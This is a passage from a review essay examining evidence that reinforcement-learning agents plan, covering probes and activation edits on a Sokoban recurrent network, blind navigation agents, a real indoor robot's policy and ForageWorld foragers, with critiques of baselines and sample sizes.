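*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) later examined a retrained DRC. On levels where the first box can block the others, the network tended to put that box on its target about four steps too early. Six steps of waiting prevented the mistake. Waiting helped more on levels with longer solutions, and the benefit shrank slightly when the wait exceeded 16 steps.

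### Reading a plan off the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that the agent would represent its plans using two concepts, each of which labels every square on the board as up, down, left, right or never.

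- *Agent approach direction* records whether the player will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction the next time.
- *Box push direction* records whether the player will push a box off the square later and, if so, which way the next one will go.

These labels are known only after the level ends, so a probe that gets them right early is predicting what the network will do.

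Each probe was very simple, with 160 weights in all. For each label, it multiplied the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square by 32 learned weights and added up the results, then predicted the label with the highest total. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the board.

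The player never visits most squares, so plain accuracy would be misleading. If 80% of the squares were labelled "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be right 80% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which scores each of the five labels separately and averages the results, so that such a probe would score below 0.2. The probes that read the hidden state did far better than the baseline. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input improved the baseline considerably but made little difference to the hidden-state probes. The network had apparently already collected the relevant information from the rest of the board and stored it at the square concerned.

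The decoded labels, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps and mistakes. Bush and colleagues watched the paths form from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the arrows first took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that kept the way clear. In other levels, two boxes initially had arrows to the same target, and then the arrows for one box switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. Their evidence for this interpretation is a set of examples from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see.

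They also made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The average macro F1 score, which compares the decoded plans with what the player later did, rose with the number of ticks. Because the score measures agreement with later behaviour, a network that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers shows why further evidence is needed. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a separate network to predict the next five moves of several Sokoban agents, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves were right. One of the agents, MuZero, uses a learned model to search explicitly through possible futures. Given only the current board and move, the network predicted MuZero's moves correctly 40% of the time. When it was also given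 the line of play that MuZero's search had explored most, it was correct 87% of the time.

Access to the DRC's hidden state improved prediction moderately, but so did access to the internal activity of an IMPALA agent, a feedforward network that Chung and colleagues classed as non-planning. They suggested that this activity might contain plans, or might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image.

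In the same experiments, Chung and colleagues ran copies of the DRC and IMPALA agents forward in an accurate learned simulation of the game and gave the predictor the simulated moves. This worked even better than giving it MuZero's plans. A reactive agent can therefore be predictable without having a plan, because an outsider who knows its policy and the rules can work out what it will do next, even though the agent has worked out only its current move.

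### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the decoded plans mattered by editing them. A probe's 32 weights for a label also define a direction in the network's activity, so adding those weights to the activity at a square pushes the network towards representing that label there:

new activity at the square = old activity + probe weights for the chosen label

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. The routes were for the player in one set of levels and for a box in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by flipping and rotating 25 designs. At every step, the researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the player or the box had set off that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level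 by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate on the player's route varied greatly from one set of random weights to another. Disturbing the squares on the short route is apparently sometimes enough to send the player the other way. The probe's weights still did much better in most cases. The result for boxes is clearest in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

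The network may still have treated "never" as a wall and simply reacted to it. Bush and colleagues offer partial evidence against this. In the examples they show, the decoded arrows changed along the whole long route, including squares that nobody had edited. A network that reacted only to a blocked square would not need to represent the rest of the new route.

In a harder version of the test, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) edited individual steps of the plan on difficult levels, rather than using purpose-built levels with two routes. They could read future box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy, but their edits to box directions changed the player's behaviour as intended only 49% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%.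 Edits to the player's own path worked only 7% of the time, or 21% on the more generous count.

These failures may occur because the network checks an edited plan's consequences and doesn't follow a plan that would ruin the level. But Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that their method could have caused the failures, because they edited one square and left contradictory information on the others. They also found that in most cases, once they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed that.

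Bush and colleagues also studied the network during training, saving a copy after every million moves for the first 50 million. They measured how well probes could decode the two concepts from each copy, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the copy solved if it could wait five steps first. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the network benefited reliably from waiting only once the concepts were well formed. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, since many things improve together as a network learns, but it connects the plans found by probes with the behaviour that first suggested planning.

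### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came much closer to describing the algorithm and no longer needed probes. The DRC's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square on the board. The researchers inspected all of them and identified 59 "path channels". A high number for a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

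To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the path channels carried over from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. So the network relies on the plan stored from earlier steps, even though the whole board is visible at every step.

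The network forms the plan using kernels, small grids of numerical weights that it applies in the same way at every square.

1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Extension kernels spread this activity one square further in the channel's direction. Some extend paths forwards from boxes and others extend them backwards from targets. Weaker kernels pass activity to a channel for a different direction, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue straight on.
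3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where short-term paths in different directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until the one with the highest activity wins.

The extension kernels amount to part of a forward model because they encode where a box will be after a push. The network learned them from reward alone. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their description to predict the effects of changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within a couple of steps, but both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times stronger let the network hold longer paths together and solve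 a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

Researchers can still disagree about whether this is search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the benefit of waiting did not track how much work a level required from A*, a standard search algorithm. The later study found something resembling a value in the path channels, where activity spreads from targets and obstacles cancel it. But the activity doesn't fall as a path gets longer, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step. The DRC still tends to take shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner.

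The explicit planner in the doorway example compares complete routes. The DRC's process is more like a competition between partial routes, some of which are eliminated by obstacles. It still represents future actions, tests them against the goal and the walls, and moves according to the result, so it plans in the sense used for that robot. This description is incomplete, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

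A high success rate for interventions does not necessarily indicate a plan. The best rate in the 2025 study, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the next action, while edits to the box-movement channels, which hold the plan, succeeded 86.3% of the time. Any controller has to represent its next action somewhere, and editing that representation will change what the controller does.

### Momentum, habit and clever probes

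Some of these tests are easier for an embodied agent to pass without planning, because its momentum makes its next movements more predictable. A Sokoban player has no momentum and can move in any open direction.

Momentum is one reason. Suppose the doorway robot is travelling at 1 metre per second and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. In half a second, it travels 50 centimetres if it coasts, 37.5 if it brakes as hard as it can, and 62.5 if it accelerates as hard as it can. Anyone who knows its current position and speed can therefore predict its position along the corridor half a second ahead to within 12.5 centimetres, whatever is controlling it. A probe that decodes the robot's future position from its hidden state may be picking up only its current position and speed.

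The control is an extrapolation baseline. The simplest one assumes that the robot will keep moving as it is now. A better one is a trained predictor that receives the robot's position, speed and recent commands, including those that have not yet taken effect because of latency. Only the accuracy that the probe adds beyond such a baseline can count as evidence of a plan, and this evidence is stronger at longer intervals. Three seconds ahead, the robot could be through the doorway or standing still half a metre from where it started. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues used raw-board probes as a similar control, and Chung and colleagues used a predictor that received only the board and current move, though neither group had to account for momentum.

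Repetition causes a similar problem. A walking robot alternates its feet, so a probe that can tell which foot is on the ground can predict the next ten steps. The baseline should therefore continue the recent pattern of actions, and the test should concentrate on moments when the pattern breaks. An experimenter can compare runs in which the robot has the same speed, posture and recent movements but will have to turn at different doors. If the probe can tell these runs apart before the turn, the repeated pattern can't explain its success. Scoring each kind of action separately, as Bush and colleagues did, also keeps the most common action from dominating the result.

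A powerful probe creates a different problem, because it may compute the plan itself. The hidden state of a Sokoban network contains the positions of the walls, boxes and targets. A large enough probe could learn to solve the level from these, and researchers could then mistake its solution for the network's plan. A linear probe with 160 weights that reads one square at a time has almost no capacity to do this. But not every network stores its plans in a form that a linear probe can read, so a larger probe may be necessary.

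Arghal and colleagues needed to tell whether their decoder was reading a plan from their maze-walking language model or working out the route itself. The decoder read the model's activity at three points in the text and predicted the next ten moves all at once, so no prediction could use the others. If it had predicted the moves one by one, it could have extended a good first guess into a plausible path by itself. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, reasoning that larger ones should consistently do better if the decoder were doing the navigation.

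The two-layer decoder did best overall. Using activity from before the model wrote out its reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for five random guesses among four moves. After the reasoning, its accuracy rose to 66.5% for the first move but fell for sequences of five or more moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the longer route towards the next move.

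Random guessing is a weak baseline for predicting moves through a maze, because an agent often goes the same way several times in a row. If the model repeated its previous move 65% of the time, a decoder that could read only the first move and predicted it five times would get all five right 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%, of the time. One-shot decoding doesn't prevent this, because the decoder can still repeat the first move in all its predictions. Comparing decoder sizes doesn't rule it out either, since a larger decoder trained on 3,000 runs may do worse just because it overfits.

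The causal evidence is weaker still. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a version of the maze with the player or the goal moved. Replacing it in a single layer, at the kind of position the probes read, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the maze or immediately before the answer. The model's activity contains information about its next few moves, but the experiments don't show that the model follows a stored plan.

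### A game that waits

Nothing in Sokoban moves until the player does, so the boxes stay in place however long the network computes before each move. The DRC learned to exploit this. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that it sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started before making a push that it can't undo, which they call pacing. The decoded plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and the only drawback was the small penalty for each step. A physical robot that circled before acting would use up time and battery, and someone might move the box in the meantime.

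Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar plans in Mini PacMan, a game in which ghosts chase the player. But the ghosts, too, move only when the game advances a step, so the network never has to act on an outdated view.

The Sokoban work therefore provides a method for testing embodied agents that act in real time, but it doesn't show whether those agents plan. It shows that training on reward alone can produce planning in a network with memory and repeated computation, at least when the environment is static and the whole board is visible. The Sokoban network was also unusually easy to inspect, because its hidden state is laid out like the board and researchers can draw the plan on it. The hidden state of a robot arm's controller has no such map, so researchers who apply these tests to navigation robots or vision-language-action models have to guess again what form a plan might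 take.

Deadlines don't necessarily prevent this kind of planning. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of each level from their probe training because the plan was still forming. In a 50 Hz control loop, five steps take 100 milliseconds, and the doorway robot travels 10 centimetres in that time. A small recurrent network could form a plan in those five steps without stopping the robot, if each pass took no more than 20 milliseconds and the plan stayed valid while the robot moved.

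## Evidence of plans in the memory of navigation robots

Unlike the Sokoban network, the recurrent networks that steer robots usually store their memory as a plain list of numbers, and no part of that list corresponds to a doorway or a corridor. To plan a route, such a network needs a record of the building's layout and a representation of what the robot will do there. Researchers have found fairly good evidence that these memories contain the layout, but the evidence that they contain an intended route is weaker and fades for movements more than a few seconds ahead.

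### Maps without eyes

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained a simulated agent that could sense only its own movement. It received its position and heading relative to its starting point, along with the coordinates of the goal. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning in 483 virtual copies of real buildings, with a reward for getting closer to the goal. No part of its network was designed for making maps.

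The blind agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time in buildings it had never visited, but its routes were far from direct. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, counting failures as zero. The blind agent averaged 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera.

One baseline for the blind agent was a "bug" algorithm, a reactive rule that heads for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follows the wall until the way is clear. Even when an oracle chose which way to turn at each wall, the algorithm's efficiency was only 46%. The blind agent also spent most of its time near walls, so it had learned something like this rule, but it was relying on something else as well.

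The blind agent relied on memory to navigate. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the network to its latest observation, it almost never succeeded. Performance improved as they let it use more past steps, up to about 1,000, or 89 metres of travel. To find out what the memory contained, they let the agent walk from start to goal and then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained separately to make the same trip with the help of such a memory. The second agent reached an efficiency of 85.0%.

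The memory accounts for only part of the increase from 62.9% to 85.0%. Second agents scored about 13 points lower, or roughly 72%, when they started with an empty memory or with one produced by moving an untrained network along the same route. Those 13 points come from what the first agent had learned to remember. Some of the remaining increase comes from the second agent attempting only the trips that the first had completed, on which the first agent's own efficiency was about 66%.

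The memory held more than a recording of the first agent's steps. It helped the second agent just as much on the return trip. The second agent cut out detours, and where the first had taken a poor route, it also crossed areas the first had never visited. A separate decoder could draw a rough map of the open floor from the memory. The map's overlap with the true layout averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for maps decoded from an untrained network's memory.

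A stored map is useful for planning but does not show that an agent plans. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict the agent's own future position. The decoders beat a chance baseline at 10 steps ahead, in which the agent can travel at most 2.5 metres. At long range they did no better than chance, and by one measure they did worse. Most of the large errors came when the agent was about to double back. As the researchers point out, an agent trained to arrive quickly wouldn't enter a dead end if it knew it would have to come out again. Its memory at that moment may have held a wrong route, or no route beyond the next few steps.

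Efficient routes are weak evidence of planning. In a side experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. The agents took nearly the shortest paths and reached every goal in that building, but they reached none in a new building because they had memorised the routes.

The results for agents that can see are less clear. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode maps from the memory of an agent with a depth camera. An untrained network's memory did slightly better than the trained agent's on the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%) but worse on a second measure. The team suspects that maps emerge only when the task offers no easier solution, and an agent that can look at a wall has less need to remember it. Most robots can see, but they also have to cope with noisy sensors and imprecise wheels, which this simulation left out, and with a world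 that keeps moving between decisions.

### A robot that computes while it drives

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, looked for plans in a robot that faces all of these difficulties. They studied 262 episodes in which a recurrent policy, trained only in simulation, drove a physical robot to a given point in a real building. The robot moved at about 0.7 metres per second and didn't stop between decisions.

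The training method comes from Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*. Three times a second, the network receives:

- a camera image and a scan of distances to nearby obstacles
- the goal's coordinates relative to the starting point, which never change during the drive
- an estimate of the robot's position from its wheels, which drifts over time
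- a second position estimate that doesn't drift but arrives only every few seconds
- its own previous command

The network combines these with its previous hidden state to produce a new one, which a single linear layer turns into one of 28 commands. Each command pairs a forward speed (0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1 metre per second) with one of seven turning speeds, ranging from 3 radians per second in one direction to 3 in the other. The robot's motor controller adjusts the motors to reach and hold those speeds until the next command arrives.

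Many simulators for navigation ignore this last stage. They move the agent instantly to its new position, as though it had no mass. Bono and colleagues added a second, faster loop that updates the simulated robot's motion ten times between decisions. Its rule for forward speed is:

new acceleration = old acceleration + Δ × (f² × (v* − v) − 2ζf × old acceleration)

Here v* is the commanded speed, v is the current speed and Δ is the 33 milliseconds between updates. The parameter f describes how quickly the robot responds, and ζ describes how strongly that response is damped. The researchers estimated both from recordings of the real robot. Turning speed follows the same kind of rule.

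In this simulation, a command takes effect one decision step, or 333 milliseconds, after the observation it is based on. At 0.7 metres per second, the robot travels 23 centimetres in that time. Its movement during that delay depends on earlier commands that the motors are still carrying out.

The agent that trained with realistic motion succeeded in 92.5% of its episodes on the real robot. An agent that had the same 28 commands but trained with instant motion succeeded in 10%. A third agent, which also trained with instant motion but had the four usual navigation commands (forward, left, right and stop), never succeeded.

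That last figure is a poor guide to what four-command agents can do in general. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021), which Janny and colleagues cite for this baseline, a separate controller handled the low-level motion. Bono and colleagues note that such robots halt between decisions, so they are slow but don't have to anticipate anything. The comparison between the two 28-command agents is fairer, and it shows that a policy for a moving robot has to learn how the robot moves. It doesn't show what form that knowledge takes in the network, because either a well-tuned set of reactions or a forward model could embody it.

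Although the paper's title refers to vision, the trained policy ignores the camera entirely and relies on the distance scan, according to *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI* by NAVER LABS Europe, the laboratory behind the work. When the developers used extra training signals to make the network depend on the camera, it still did very well in simulation but failed completely on the real robot. The evidence about plans therefore concerns an agent that steers by the distances to things around it.

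### Predicting and correcting

Janny and colleagues argue that the policy estimates its position in two stages. It predicts where its last command will have taken it and then uses its sensors to correct the prediction. Engineers build the same cycle into a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object with noisy sensors. In its simplest form the correction is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

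K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the sensor reading gets. Suppose the doorway robot's estimate puts it 3 metres from the box, and it is driving towards the box at 1 metre per second. A third of a second later it should be 2.67 metres away. If its scanner reads 2.75 metres and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 2.69 metres. The recurrent network has all the inputs for this calculation, but nobody programmed the formula into it.

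Janny and colleagues looked for the two stages, prediction and correction, by disturbing each one. They changed the simulated robot's dynamics, which makes a learned prediction wrong but leaves the sensors accurate, and they added noise to the odometry, which disrupts the correction. An agent that combines prediction with sensing should be sensitive to both changes.

A robot can fail when its dynamics change even if it never predicts anything, so sensitivity to the dynamics is only limited evidence of planning. For example, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second squared needs 50 centimetres to stop, so a reactive rule that brakes at that distance from an obstacle works. If the brakes become half as strong, the robot needs a full metre and hits the obstacle. Better evidence would be an estimate, decoded from the hidden state, whose error has the size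 and direction that the old dynamics imply and shrinks as new readings arrive.

A similar test on the real robot came about by accident. For safety, the robot has a "software bumper", a separate program that overrides the policy's commands to slow or stop the robot near obstacles. The simulator did not include the bumper at first. NAVER LABS Europe reports that the robot then hesitated at doors and narrow passages, tried several times to get through and sometimes turned back. After the developers added the bumper to the simulation and trained the agent with it, the robot passed through much more smoothly. They conclude that the agent had learned to anticipate the bumper's interventions. It could instead have learned which commands get the robot through a door when the bumper is active, without representing the effect of each command.

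Bono and colleagues trained their network on a second task alongside reinforcement learning. A small additional output had to predict where the goal lay relative to the robot's current position, and the simulator supplied the correct answer. This task directly encourages the network to keep an up-to-date position in memory. The laboratory credits reinforcement learning alone with producing the learned model of the robot's motion, but at least part of the network's ability to track the robot's position may come from this supervised training.

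The robot still very likely makes some kind of prediction, because the delay is long and its speed changes constantly. The forward-model theorem also supports this conclusion when tasks vary enough. But a forecast of 333 milliseconds only compensates for the delay.

### Six seconds ahead

To look for evidence of planning, Janny and colleagues trained probes to predict the robot's positions over its next 20 decisions, a little over six seconds, from its hidden state. Three versions of the probe had position errors of 0.767, 0.564 and 0.441. If these errors are in metres, they are small compared with the 4.7 metres that the robot covers in that time at its usual speed. Janny and colleagues interpret them as signs of fairly precise plans over a short horizon.

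Besides the hidden state, the most accurate probe received the goal and an action that the robot took after the moment from which the probe was predicting. The robot tends to move towards the goal, so the goal's position helps the probe predict whether or not the robot has a plan. The later action is a bigger problem. A command to turn at 3 radians per second, held for one decision step, would turn the robot about 57 degrees if the motors responded at once. Given such a command, the probe can get the direction of the turn from the command instead of from the robot's memory. The two less accurate probes are therefore a better guide to whether that memory contains a plan.

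Even they need an extrapolation baseline, and Janny and colleagues don't report one that assumes constant velocity. They also don't say whether the errors are averaged over all 20 steps or are only for the last step, which makes a large difference.

As a rough calculation, suppose the robot always drives at 0.7 metres per second. In some six-second stretches it goes straight, and extrapolation has no error. In the others it makes one right-angle turn halfway through, and extrapolation is wrong by an average of 0.91 metres over the 20 steps and by 3.3 metres at the last step. The table gives the share of stretches that would have to include a turn for extrapolation to be exactly as accurate as each probe. If turns are rarer than this, extrapolation is more accurate.

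| Error of the probe | Break-even share if the error is an average over 20 steps | Break-even share if the error is for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.767 | 85% | 23% |
| 0.564 | 62% | 17% |
| 0.441 | 49% | 13% |

If the errors apply to the last step, the probes are impressive, because a robot in an office building surely turns in more than a quarter of its six-second stretches. If the errors are averages, constant-velocity extrapolation might do as well as the probe with an error of 0.564, unless the robot was turning most of the time. Gentle curves and changes of speed in real drives would make extrapolation less accurate. The published figures therefore don't show whether the probes beat extrapolation.

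Even if a probe can decode the next 4.7 metres of a robot's path from its memory, the memory may not contain a plan. That stretch often lies within range of the scanner, so the probe might predict the likely path from the walls, the robot's speed and the direction of the goal. To rule this out, researchers could edit the decoded path in the robot's memory at a junction where both ways are open, leave the record of the walls unchanged, and see which way the robot goes. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test in Sokoban.

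### A change of route in a crowded building

The evidence about longer plans comes from another part of the network, a value function learned during training. It estimates how much reward the agent will still collect before the episode ends. The estimate should be high when success looks close and low when the robot is stuck. After training, Janny and colleagues examined the value function for signs of long-term planning.

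In one episode that NAVER LABS Europe describes, two routes led to the goal. The robot took the slightly longer one, through a door, and found people blocking the way. It turned south to look for an alternative, and its value estimate fell. It then tried to go north but met glass panels, and the estimate became negative. When the robot gave up on this route and turned back, the estimate rose sharply. It returned to the blocked place, tried the other door and reached the goal, where the estimate settled at 2.5, the reward for success. The laboratory regards this as some evidence that the agent has an idea of where it is in a plan made up of paths.

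The value estimate rose at the turning point, before the robot had got any closer to the goal along the route it finally took, but this could happen without a plan. A value function learns from thousands of drives how they usually turn out. If robots that have just left a dead end usually succeed, the estimate should rise as soon as the robot leaves one, even without any representation of the second door. The robot was trained with proximal policy optimisation, which uses the value estimate for learning but not for choosing commands. The value output and the policy might both depend on a stored plan, or both might respond to the same change in the situation.

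The timing could help separate these explanations. If the estimate rose while the robot was still facing the glass, with its readings unchanged, something in its memory must have changed first. A rise that began only after the robot turned could just reflect the new view. Showing a pattern would still take many such episodes, and this one was chosen because the robot appeared to change its plan.

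Janny and colleagues also compared the agent with an expert planner. NAVER LABS Europe describes a similar comparison, with an algorithm that has perfect information, and uses colours on a map of the building to show the quality of the agent's decisions. The robot often turned back at doors and narrow passages, which the developers traced to the software bumper. A planner with a good map but an inaccurate model of how the robot responds near obstacles would have trouble in the same places. Unlike the expert, the agent also has no information about a blocked corridor until it sees it.

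The conclusion that the agent has no correct long-term plans leaves open whether it has bad plans or none, because disagreement with an expert can't distinguish the two. Long-term agreement would have been just as ambiguous, because an agent can memorise a single building instead of planning, as some did. One of the robot's failures, which Janny and colleagues call "tunnel vision", fits an agent that looks only a few seconds ahead. The laboratory lists long-term planning as future work, aiming for robots that use common sense to avoid routes likely to be blocked.

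### Erasing the memory

If the robot follows a plan stored in its memory, erasing that memory should disrupt its driving. Janny and colleagues erased the hidden state at regular intervals to find out how much the agent depended on it. Each erasure removes everything in the memory, however, and NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* reports that the memory contains elements of a map. It may also hold the robot's speed and recent commands, which a delayed controller needs even if it never plans. A robot that drives badly after an erasure may therefore have lost a plan or any of this other information.

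A robot that drives well after its memory is erased may still be planning. The network receives the goal's coordinates and a position estimate at every step, so it can immediately compute the direction of the goal. If it can form a plan in about five steps, as the Sokoban network does, it would have a new one in under two seconds. Only a plan that depended on something out of sight, such as a locked door further back, would be permanently lost.

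A network that has never restarted in the middle of a drive may also react badly when its memory is suddenly erased, which would make it seem more dependent on memory than it is. Wijmans and colleagues saw this with their blind agents, which did better with a short memory if they had trained with it from the beginning.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Janny and colleagues ran 262 episodes, a large number for a physical robot, but divided them among many conditions. They report 14 episodes for several conditions, but the success rates of 85, 80, 75 and 40% fit 20 episodes and can't come from 14. Even with 20 episodes, a result of 85% is compatible with a true success rate from about 64 to 95%, and 75% with one from about 53 to 89%. Samples of this size are enough to detect a drop to 40%, but too small to show that a change did any harm when the robot succeeded two fewer times in 20.

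### Does a longer delay produce longer plans?

Janny and colleagues varied the delay between observation and decision on the robot from 325 down to 130 milliseconds. This tests how the policy handles latency, but not whether training with a different delay would have led to different plans, because the same network, trained with a fixed delay of 333 milliseconds, controlled the robot at every setting. If the network always extrapolates by 333 milliseconds, then at a delay of 130 milliseconds it would place the robot about 14 centimetres too far ahead, though fresher readings might help it more than this error hurts.

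To measure how delay affects what can be decoded from an agent, researchers would have to train copies of the same agent at several delays and compare them. Neither Janny and colleagues nor Wijmans and colleagues did this. López and colleagues trained their simulated infant at three delays, but they compared how fast it learned and how it moved.

Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge when a task rules out easy solutions. Plans could emerge for the same reason, because a long delay prevents the robot from relying on reactions to what is in front of it now. But the robot may instead learn to forecast only far enough ahead to cover the delay, or to drive more slowly.

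A sweep over training delays could distinguish planning from delay compensation by measuring how far ahead a probe beats extrapolation in each copy of the agent. If the agent only compensates for delay, raising the training delay from 100 to 500 milliseconds should extend the probe's useful range by about 400 milliseconds, or 28 centimetres of travel at 0.7 metres per second. If the delay leads the agent to plan, the range should grow by much more, and the probe should begin to predict which of two doors the robot will use while it is still several metres from both. The researchers would have to compare the copies at the same speed, since a slow robot is easier to predict, and test each copy at every delay to separate the effect of training from the effect of the test.

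## Anticipation in foraging agents, real-time games and fast robot skills

Momentum and a view of the walls might explain the six seconds of driving that researchers decoded from the indoor robot's memory. Studies of simulated foragers and game players report longer horizons of up to 100 steps or 90 seconds. Momentum can't explain a correct prediction 90 seconds ahead, but habits and the layout of the world might. Robots that play football or table tennis must instead anticipate events that are over in a fraction of a second.

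### Foragers that return to their food

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid in which an agent has to stay alive. The agent sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. It eats cows, which spread out from fixed spawning points. Hunting depletes them, so the agent has to leave a patch and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they can see it. The agent must also sleep, and it can't move while asleep. Each episode has a new layout and can last 100,000 steps, though the agent usually dies much sooner.

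The agent earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 fewer for each one below half. It is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 512 numbers, trained by model-free reinforcement learning for 3 billion steps. The researchers also trained a small extra output to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point.

Early in training, agents stayed near the start for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds, they abruptly began to travel. In a new arena, a fully trained agent walked in widening loops around its starting point, then switched to fairly direct trips back to places where it had found food. Agents without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died sooner, so the return trips depend on memory.

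To find out how agents chose among patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 observations from five agents. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They also avoided patches where they had met predators, though this effect was much weaker. Together the variables explained only a modest part of the choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.12, where 0 means no explanatory power).

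This analysis assumes that the agent chose a patch 50 steps before it ate there, but the agent may have been wandering at that point and come across the cows later. The model also leaves out the distance to each patch. Recently visited patches tend to be close, so a habit of turning back towards the last good feeding place could produce much the same preferences. That habit requires memory, but the agent doesn't need to compare future trips.

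### A plan or a patrol route

Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their stronger claim, that the agents have a capacity for long-range memory and planning, on decoding. For each interval, they trained a separate linear decoder to estimate from the hidden state where the agent had been that many steps earlier or would be that many steps later. They trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The decoders beat the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so a horizon of that length could cover the trip to the next meal.

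But the only baseline was the agent's average displacement per step. A decoder that can read the agent's current position can already predict fairly well where it will be in 50 steps, because the agent moves at most one square per step, often doubles back, and spends about a quarter of its time asleep. Current position is equally informative about the recent past, which may be why the decoders worked about as far back as they did forward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no extrapolation baseline that would account for what current position reveals.

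The hidden state encoded the current position because the researchers had trained the network to report it. When they removed this training, decoders could predict past and future positions no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced the position information. The agents' movement patterns hardly changed without it, although they did worse in large arenas.

The decoders also failed to estimate positions relative to the agent's own body, such as "20 squares ahead and 5 to the left". They would fail in this way if they were decoding the agent's present position, which is close to its future position when the agent does not go far. The failure could also arise because linear decoders cannot easily rotate a map to match the agent's heading.

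The decoders seem to have used more than the agent's present position, because those for past and future positions relied on increasingly different parts of the hidden state at longer intervals. A stored destination would explain this, but so would the direction of travel along a habitual circuit. If an agent always patrols clockwise, its position and direction are enough to predict where it will be 50 steps later. ForageWorld may encourage such circuits, because every arena has the same size and orientation and the agent always starts in the middle. A single decoder worked across many arenas with different layouts.

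Testing the decoder at a fork, where the agent might visit either of two patches, could help distinguish a plan from a fixed patrol route. If the decoder could predict which patch the agent would visit when its position, recent path and hunger were the same in both cases, a fixed route would no longer explain the decoder's success.

### Decoded goals in Dota 2

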